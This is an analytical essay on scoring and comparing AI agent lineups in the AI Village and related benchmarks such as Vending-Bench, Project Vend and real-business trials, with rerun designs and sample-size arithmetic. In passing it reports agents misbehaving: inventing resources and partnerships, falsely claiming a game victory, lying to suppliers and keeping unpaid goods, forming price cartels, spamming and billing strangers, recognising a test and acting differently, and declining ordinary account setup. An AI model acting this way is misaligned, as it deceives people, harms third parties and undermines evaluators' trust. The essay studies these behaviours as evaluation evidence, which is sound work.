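These comparisons remove most of the problems in the table of changed conditions. Both agents had the same instructions, running hours and internet, and nearly the same software. They needed no donors or guests, so neither novelty nor the size of the audience mattered much. To compare two models, a scorer should nearly always choose two agents in the same week over two lineups a year apart.

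Some differences between the agents remain:

- **Memory.** Sonnet had been in the Village for almost nine months by the end of December and Opus for about five weeks. Sonnet knew the tools better but had also had more time to pick up bad habits, so it's unclear whom this favoured.
- **Only one copy of each.** Another copy of Opus might have made ten exhibits, or 25.
- **Influence from other agents.** In the games contest, Tekofsky reports, some agents copied others' choice of game and scored higher than they would have alone. Agents that share a chat are not separate tests of their models.
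- **Choice of examples.** Opus and Sonnet shared about five goals in 2025, and the review gives counts for both agents in only two of them. The organisers may have picked the clearest cases.

As described earlier, the counts are limited because most of the chess matches were probably unfinished and nobody has judged the exhibits' quality. Together they are still decent evidence that Opus worked faster than Sonnet, which matches the organisers' more general impression of the two agents. They are much weaker evidence about late-2025 agents as a group, because GPT-5 was also newer than Sonnet and spent the whole chess tournament failing to log in.

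Speed alone can be misleading, even when two agents work side by side. In the first two weeks of the 2025 fundraiser, GPT-4o performed 109 computer actions per active hour and o1 performed 75. But according to GPT-4o's machine-written profile, it kept mistakenly opening a drawing program instead of its email.

The organisers' remaining evidence is that some failures disappeared. o3 regularly abandoned its goals for spreadsheets and invented resources such as a phone, while GPT-5.2 has done neither. Gemini 2.5 Pro despaired and gave up, while Gemini 3 Pro keeps going. These comparisons are more reliable across months than donation totals, because an agent doesn't need an audience to stay on task. A scorer can sometimes measure these failures too. GPT-4o, which kept pausing itself, left a day before o1 but had 12 fewer active hours, so it was probably inactive for about a third of its time.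 The dataset records every pause, so a researcher could calculate the same figure for GPT-5.4.

However, GPT-5.2 had much less time to fail than o3. It joined after mid-November 2025, so it had spent at most six or seven weeks in the Village by the end of the year. o3 made things up so often that six weeks would probably have been enough to notice the same habit in GPT-5.2, but rarer problems could have been missed.

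The organisers also removed some of the worst performers. Grok 4 left in October because it couldn't use the Village's tools, and o3 left after months of spreading false information. Average performance would have risen after these departures even if no new model had been any better. The removals don't affect the comparison of Opus with Sonnet, but they do affect any general impression that the Village was working better by winter.

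The organisers' claim, made by Tekofsky, that late-2025 agents tend to be more truthful is doubtful. In October and November 2025, four Claude models sent hundreds of outreach emails, most of which contained false claims. Two of the four, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had joined only weeks earlier. The newer models invented many partnerships, though they may well invent fewer phones and budgets than earlier models did.

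### Ranking the models

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open-world evaluations "cannot cleanly rank models". They argue that with only a few runs, results can vary more between runs than between agents. Such evaluations are most useful for finding out what an agent can do at all, which fits Tekofsky's description of the Village's results as existence proofs.

They also point out that the internet changes. An agent that attempts a task a year later can find more information about it, perhaps including somebody's account of doing it, so the two attempts are no longer comparable. In the Village, the sites that agents can use also change. Tekofsky notes that the 2026 agents promoted their fundraiser on a new message board for AI agents. If it had existed earlier, the 2025 agents might also have spent their weeks there and raised less.

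Repeated wins are the best grounds for ranking models in the Village. Tekofsky reports that Claude agents led on nearly every goal in 2025 and names only two that other models clearly won, the debates (o3) and the chess tournament (DeepSeek-V3.2). A lead that recurs across charity, merchandise and games is harder to explain by luck than a single win. Having more models doesn't explain it either, since seven of the year's 19 models came from Anthropic and eight from OpenAI. Tekofsky and the machine-written summary disagree about which model won the games contest, but both name a Claude model, so that disagreement doesn't affect Claude's lead.

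Still, the Claude models' wins are not independent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised most of the money in the first goal and publicised the second with the Twitter account it had built. A single copy of Claude Opus 4 won both the store contest and, by Tekofsky's judgement, the games contest. A few successful copies with useful accounts and notes could produce the same pattern as a better family of models. The organisers also saw the results before deciding who had led, and many goals had no agreed way to win. Claude models were probably the best suited to the Village in 2025, but the record provides little evidence for ranking the others.

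A test that both lineups' models had taken under the same conditions would be a good outside check on whether the 2026 lineup was more capable. The app-publishing run provides only the 2026 half of such a check, since its agent used Claude Opus 4.6, one of the four main agents in that year's fundraiser. Opus built an app, published its privacy policy and filled in Apple's forms in about 45 minutes. In the 2025 fundraiser, according to AI Digest's machine-written profile, o1 spent six days trying to send one email with an attachment.

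The two agents had different software and different jobs, so comparing them can't measure how much the models improved. But the comparison makes it unlikely that the total was lower because the newer agents were worse at operating a computer. If they were worse at anything, it was probably deciding whom to ask for money and how.

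## Running a goal again so that scores can be compared

Each lineup in the public Village gets only one attempt at a goal, but the organisers can also start a "side village", a temporary copy whose agents begin with empty memories. The Thing of Things interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests* describes two such small tests. There are at least five ways to repeat a goal in full.

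| Design | Question it answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Several fresh copies of one lineup | How much of a score is luck? | Fresh agents lack the notes, accounts and followers of the public ones |
| Old and new lineups at the same time | Are the newer models better at this goal? | Both lineups may depend on the same donors or customers |
| One model swapped, the rest unchanged | What does that model add to the team? | The answer may not hold for other teammates |
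| One agent alone and a group | Does working together help? | The group uses several times as many agent-hours |
| A simulated public | Any of these, without bothering real people | Simulated people may not behave like real ones |

Fresh copies are the natural design to try first, because the other designs also need an estimate of how much luck affects scores. But fresh agents can behave differently from those with long memories. When the organisers asked fresh agents to open Twitter accounts, the Claude models all declined, for ethical reasons or because of a CAPTCHA. Claude agents in the main Village have tweeted without such ethical objections, although the organisers had helped set up their accounts.

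As a compromise, the organisers could start every copy with the same saved notes. They could also use the notes to test whether Gemini 2.5 Pro blames software bugs for its misclicks because of its notes or would do so without them. They could run five copies with the notes and five without, and count how often each one reports a bug that isn't there.

Running old and new lineups at the same time would avoid the one-year gap between the two fundraisers. The #best and #rest rooms already have newer and older models working in the same week, so the organisers could give both rooms the same goal and the same number of agents. They can't postpone this comparison indefinitely, because agents sometimes leave when AI companies shut their models down, as Binksmith mentions.

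Testing the effect of swapping one model requires two teams that differ in a single member. The new model would start with no notes, so the other team should get a fresh copy of the old model, also without notes. Otherwise, the notes could affect the comparison. The result would also depend on the teammates. o3's invented mailing list did so much damage in 2025 because the other agents believed it existed, and replacing o3 might have mattered much less in a more sceptical team.

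A scorer comparing one agent with a group has to choose whether to give them equal runtime or equal agent-hours. If runtime is equal, a group of four gets four times as many agent-hours. If agent-hours are equal, the single agent runs for four times as long, which could help it a lot if it has to wait for replies. The scorer should also choose the single agent beforehand, because the best of four solo runs will probably have benefited from luck.

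### Two campaigns with one audience

Simultaneous runs have the same internet and the same news, but they may compete for the same people. Suppose 20 people are willing to give $30 each to a fundraiser run by AI. One campaign on its own could raise $600. Two equally good campaigns would raise about $300 each. If one is slightly more persuasive and wins over three of the other's donors, it raises $390 and the other raises $210. The more persuasive campaign looks almost twice as good, even though either might have raised $600 alone.

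Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has measured how much competition changes scores in a simulation. In its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three models each ran a vending machine alone six times, then competed at one location in four more games.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance when competing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
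| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three earned less, but by different percentages, and Opus moved from third place to second. Its $164 lead over Grok is too small to mean much after four games, but Grok's solo lead of about $1,300 over Opus disappeared.

Competitors can also cooperate. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games. Two teams of Village agents might collude if they found each other online, so the organisers should block contact between them. Teams that never meet may still have the same ideas. When the organisers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to start separate blogs, both gave their first essay the same title.

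The simplest remedy is to divide the audience at random. AI Digest could send half its newsletter subscribers a link to one campaign and the other half a link to the other. People could still share links, but each team would start with an audience of the same size.

### The organisers' side runs

In the review of 2025, Tekofsky mentions single-agent runs in which one agent typically did about as well as the whole Village, at a fraction of the cost. This may be the most useful result so far for anyone planning repeats, but the review doesn't name the goals or the agents, or give any scores. The choice of agent matters a great deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would probably have come close to the 2025 fundraising total alone, because it did most of the work, but GPT-4o probably wouldn't have.

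The other side run repeated the August 2025 games goal without a shared chat. Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes the original, in which seven agents played for three hours a day over five days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up on chess, solitaire, Sudoku and Minesweeper before following Claude Opus 4 to 2048, where its best score was 3,076 against Opus's 3,036. In the repeat, according to Tekofsky, agents stuck with whichever game they tried first. A score from the original contest therefore depends partly on how good the other agents' ideas were.

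This experiment is well chosen because it tests the effect of removing one thing. But the organisers haven't published its scores, the number of repeats or the lineup. Counting completed games wouldn't have helped them much, because Binksmith says the agents won none in the original. Claude Opus 4.1 announced a victory in mahjong without having matched a single pair of tiles. When every agent scores zero, a repeat needs a finer metric, such as the best score in 2048. The games goals of June 2026 aren't repeats, since their rules and wording were different.

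Outsiders may fill some of the gaps. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, has an AI Village stream. Its fellows can run their own experimental Village on the organisers' compute budget if the organisers approve the project. Suggested projects include testing whether several models do better together than alone, and comparing mixed teams with teams of similar models.

### A simulated shop and real ones

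Vending-Bench is a repeatable way to score how well a model runs a business. In the first version (Petersson, 2025), results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs where it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on a tangent, and rarely recovered.

In *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' benchmark, an agent gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, and some go out of business. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The score is the agent's final bank balance, and the leaderboard shows the average of five runs.

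GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn $63,000, about four times Astra's total.

The simulation's big advantages over the Village are that every model faces the same market and no real person loses money when an agent lies. GPT-6 Sol, for example, lied to its suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for. The disadvantage is that somebody had to decide how simulated customers behave. Simulating donors would be worse, because the programmer would choose how generous they were, and the dollars raised would mean nothing outside the simulation.

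A model may also recognise the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on an Andon Labs post from November, Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the Vending-Bench paper and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. It ordered in small quantities, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th, though it is unclear how much its suspicion contributed to that result. Running a goal with the real public doesn't entirely remove the problem, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote in the real Village that it was Day 274 "in this simulation".

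Anthropic's Project Vend has the opposite strengths. It is a real shop in the company's offices, run by a Claude agent that staff call Claudius. The Decoder reports that in the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and lost money, partly because it sold tungsten cubes far too cheaply. Anthropic also says that Claudius didn't take a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online.

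The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and added shops in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. But it also gave Claudius software for keeping track of customers and kept changing the set-up, so the two phases weren't clearly separated. As with the Village's two fundraisers, this makes it hard to tell how much the newer models contributed. Running Claude 3.7 Sonnet again with the new tools would help to separate the effect of the models from that of the tools.

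Andon Labs also runs real vending machines, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a useful rule. When an agent asks for help with ordering or restocking, staff may provide it for a fee, so human help automatically lowers the profit. The Village could use the same rule in a store contest, although the ranking might depend on the size of the fee.

The closest thing to a repeated Village goal is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026. Three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 per business, and every business lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the businesses opened on 30 November and that all 12 sales came through Google Ads.

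| Model | Result of each business | Average | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$18, −$30, −$64, −$81, −$254 | −$89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$95, −$104, −$134, −$177, −$503 | −$203 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | −$130, −$265, −$273, −$303, −$311 | −$256 | 1 |

A single run can be misleading. If each model had run only one of its five businesses, chosen at random, Gemini would have beaten Claude 28% of the time, and Claude would have beaten GPT 16% of the time.

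But repeating a goal doesn't fix a bad metric. GPT came first by spending little and selling nothing, and Faisal reports that it turned away paying customers. Claude made nearly all the sales, only weeks after it placed 12th in the simulation. The two tests differ in many ways, but a scorer shouldn't assume that a model's rank with simulated customers will hold with real ones.

### How many runs a comparison needs

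The number of runs needed depends on how much the score varies by luck and how large a difference the scorer wants to detect. The standard deviation of a fundraising total, its typical distance from the average, could plausibly be as large as the average itself. For example, Claude's five businesses, which had real customers, made 4, 0, 1, 2 and 4 sales, with an average of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 1.8.

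Suppose also that the totals follow a log-normal distribution, in which most runs raise modest amounts and a few raise a lot. The logarithms of the totals then follow a bell curve. The scorer wants an 80% chance of detecting a lineup that raises twice as much, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

1. On the logarithmic scale, the variance is σ² = ln(1 + 1²) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The 1 that is squared is the standard deviation divided by the average.
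2. A doubling is a difference of δ = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 on the same scale.
3. The 5% false-alarm rate corresponds to 1.96 standard errors and the 80% chance of detection to another 0.84, which makes 2.8.
4. The number of runs per lineup is n = 2σ² × 2.8² / δ² = 2 × 0.693 × 7.84 / 0.480 ≈ 22.6.

The scorer therefore needs 23 runs of each lineup, or 46 in total. The formula includes a 2 because luck affects both lineups. The same formula gives the number of runs per lineup for other cases.

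| Standard deviation as a share of the average | To detect 50% more | To detect twice as much | To detect four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22 | 8 | 2 |
| 100% | 67 | 23 | 6 |
| 200% | 154 | 53 | 14 |

The smallest numbers of runs are slightly too low, so a careful scorer would add a run or two. The formula also fails if a run raises nothing, because zero has no logarithm. In that case the scorer could compare the runs by rank instead.

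The 2025 fundraiser raised about four times as much as the 2026 one, so six to eight runs of each would probably have been enough to rule out luck. Vending-Bench needs fewer runs to detect a difference that large because its scores vary less, but five runs are too few to separate models with similar scores. Andon Labs lists GPT-6 Astra's score as $15,515 ± $1,074, which is 8% above GPT-6 Sol's. Assuming both models' scores vary equally, detecting that difference takes about 15 runs of each model if the ± figure is a standard deviation, or about 70 if it is a standard error.

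At the earlier rate of $7.60 per agent-hour, 46 repeats of the 2025 fundraiser would cost about $92,000, or nine months of spending at the Village's June 2026 rate. If each repeat used only one agent, the total would be about $23,000. Andon Labs paid $104 per simulated year with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so 23 runs of each would cost about $21,000.

The main obstacle to rerunning a fundraiser is a shortage of donors, not money. The 2025 campaign had at most 26 donors. Spread over 46 runs, that is about one donor for every two campaigns, so most would raise nothing, whichever lineup ran them. The organisers could give each run an equal advertising budget to buy its own audience, but this would change the goal, because finding an audience for free was a large part of the job.

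Repeated runs would also burden the public. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make money. They earned nothing, sent 2,797 spam emails and billed strangers $12,431 through invoices that the company then voided. At that rate per agent, 46 runs would send more than 18,000 spam emails. The Village's approval rule would stop most of these emails, but somebody would have to read all the requests for approval.

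Goals that don't need the public are better candidates for repetition. The museum goal took about 20 hours per agent, so running an old model and a new model solo 23 times each would cost about $7,000. The organisers could then check whether Claude Opus 4.5 really makes twice as many exhibits as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Human judges could also rate a sample for quality without knowing which model made each exhibit.

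### The released logs

Researchers can also learn more from past runs by using the dataset that the organisers released in 2026, which covers almost the whole record of the Village. The organisers host it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and update it about once a week. According to AI Digest, it contains about 123,000 chat messages, 37,000 computer sessions and 165,000 memory entries. It also covers 1.14 million single turns at the computer, most with a screenshot. Applicants for access must describe their project and may not use the data to train AI systems without written permission.

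| Score | Can a researcher recompute it from the logs? |
|---|---|
| Runtime hours and agent-hours | Yes, from the times when agents start, stop and pause |
| Human messages in the chat | Yes, although help given elsewhere may be missing |
| False reports by agents | Often, by comparing the report with the screenshots |
| Cost of a goal | Roughly, since the data lists token usage per agent and not per goal |
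| Donations and orders | Only what an agent had on its screen; the platforms hold the full record |
| Attendance at events | No, only what people told the agents |
| Size of the audience | No, because the organisers left out viewers' accounts |

The timestamps could settle several open questions, such as when the organisers closed the chat in 2025 and how many hours the agents had before the 2026 event. The logs also help explain why the machine-written summaries are unreliable. AI Digest warns that the models wrote the summaries without seeing inside the computer sessions.

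Some simple counts need care. The data comes with a short program that counts the word "genuinely", which Claude agents have used 2.3 times as often as all other agents combined. That ratio depends partly on how many Claude agents there are and how much they write, so a fair comparison would divide each group's count by the number of words it wrote. The same applies to counts of lies, apologies or finished tasks.

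The logs contain more than a million turns but only one attempt at each public goal, so they can't show how a second attempt would have gone. Outsiders can't easily run a goal again because the Village's software is private and the release leaves out the exact prompts. The organisers may share those prompts with researchers they have vetted.

Most of the published analyses are about the agents' behaviour. Before the release, Kozobarich and Ophira Horwitz wrote a guest post on AI Digest's *Village blog* about the failures of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Later posts on AI Digest's home page include another guest post on how Gemini 2.5 Pro's misalignment compounds over time, a study of persuasion by DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a post on the winners of a hackathon. No title on the home page mentions a recalculated score for a fundraiser, store or event.

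A good first project for AI Digest's data analysis grants would be to recalculate the agent-hours and human help for every goal that the organisers have repeated. This would need no new runs, and it would replace many of the estimates that comparisons between 2025 and 2026 now rely on.
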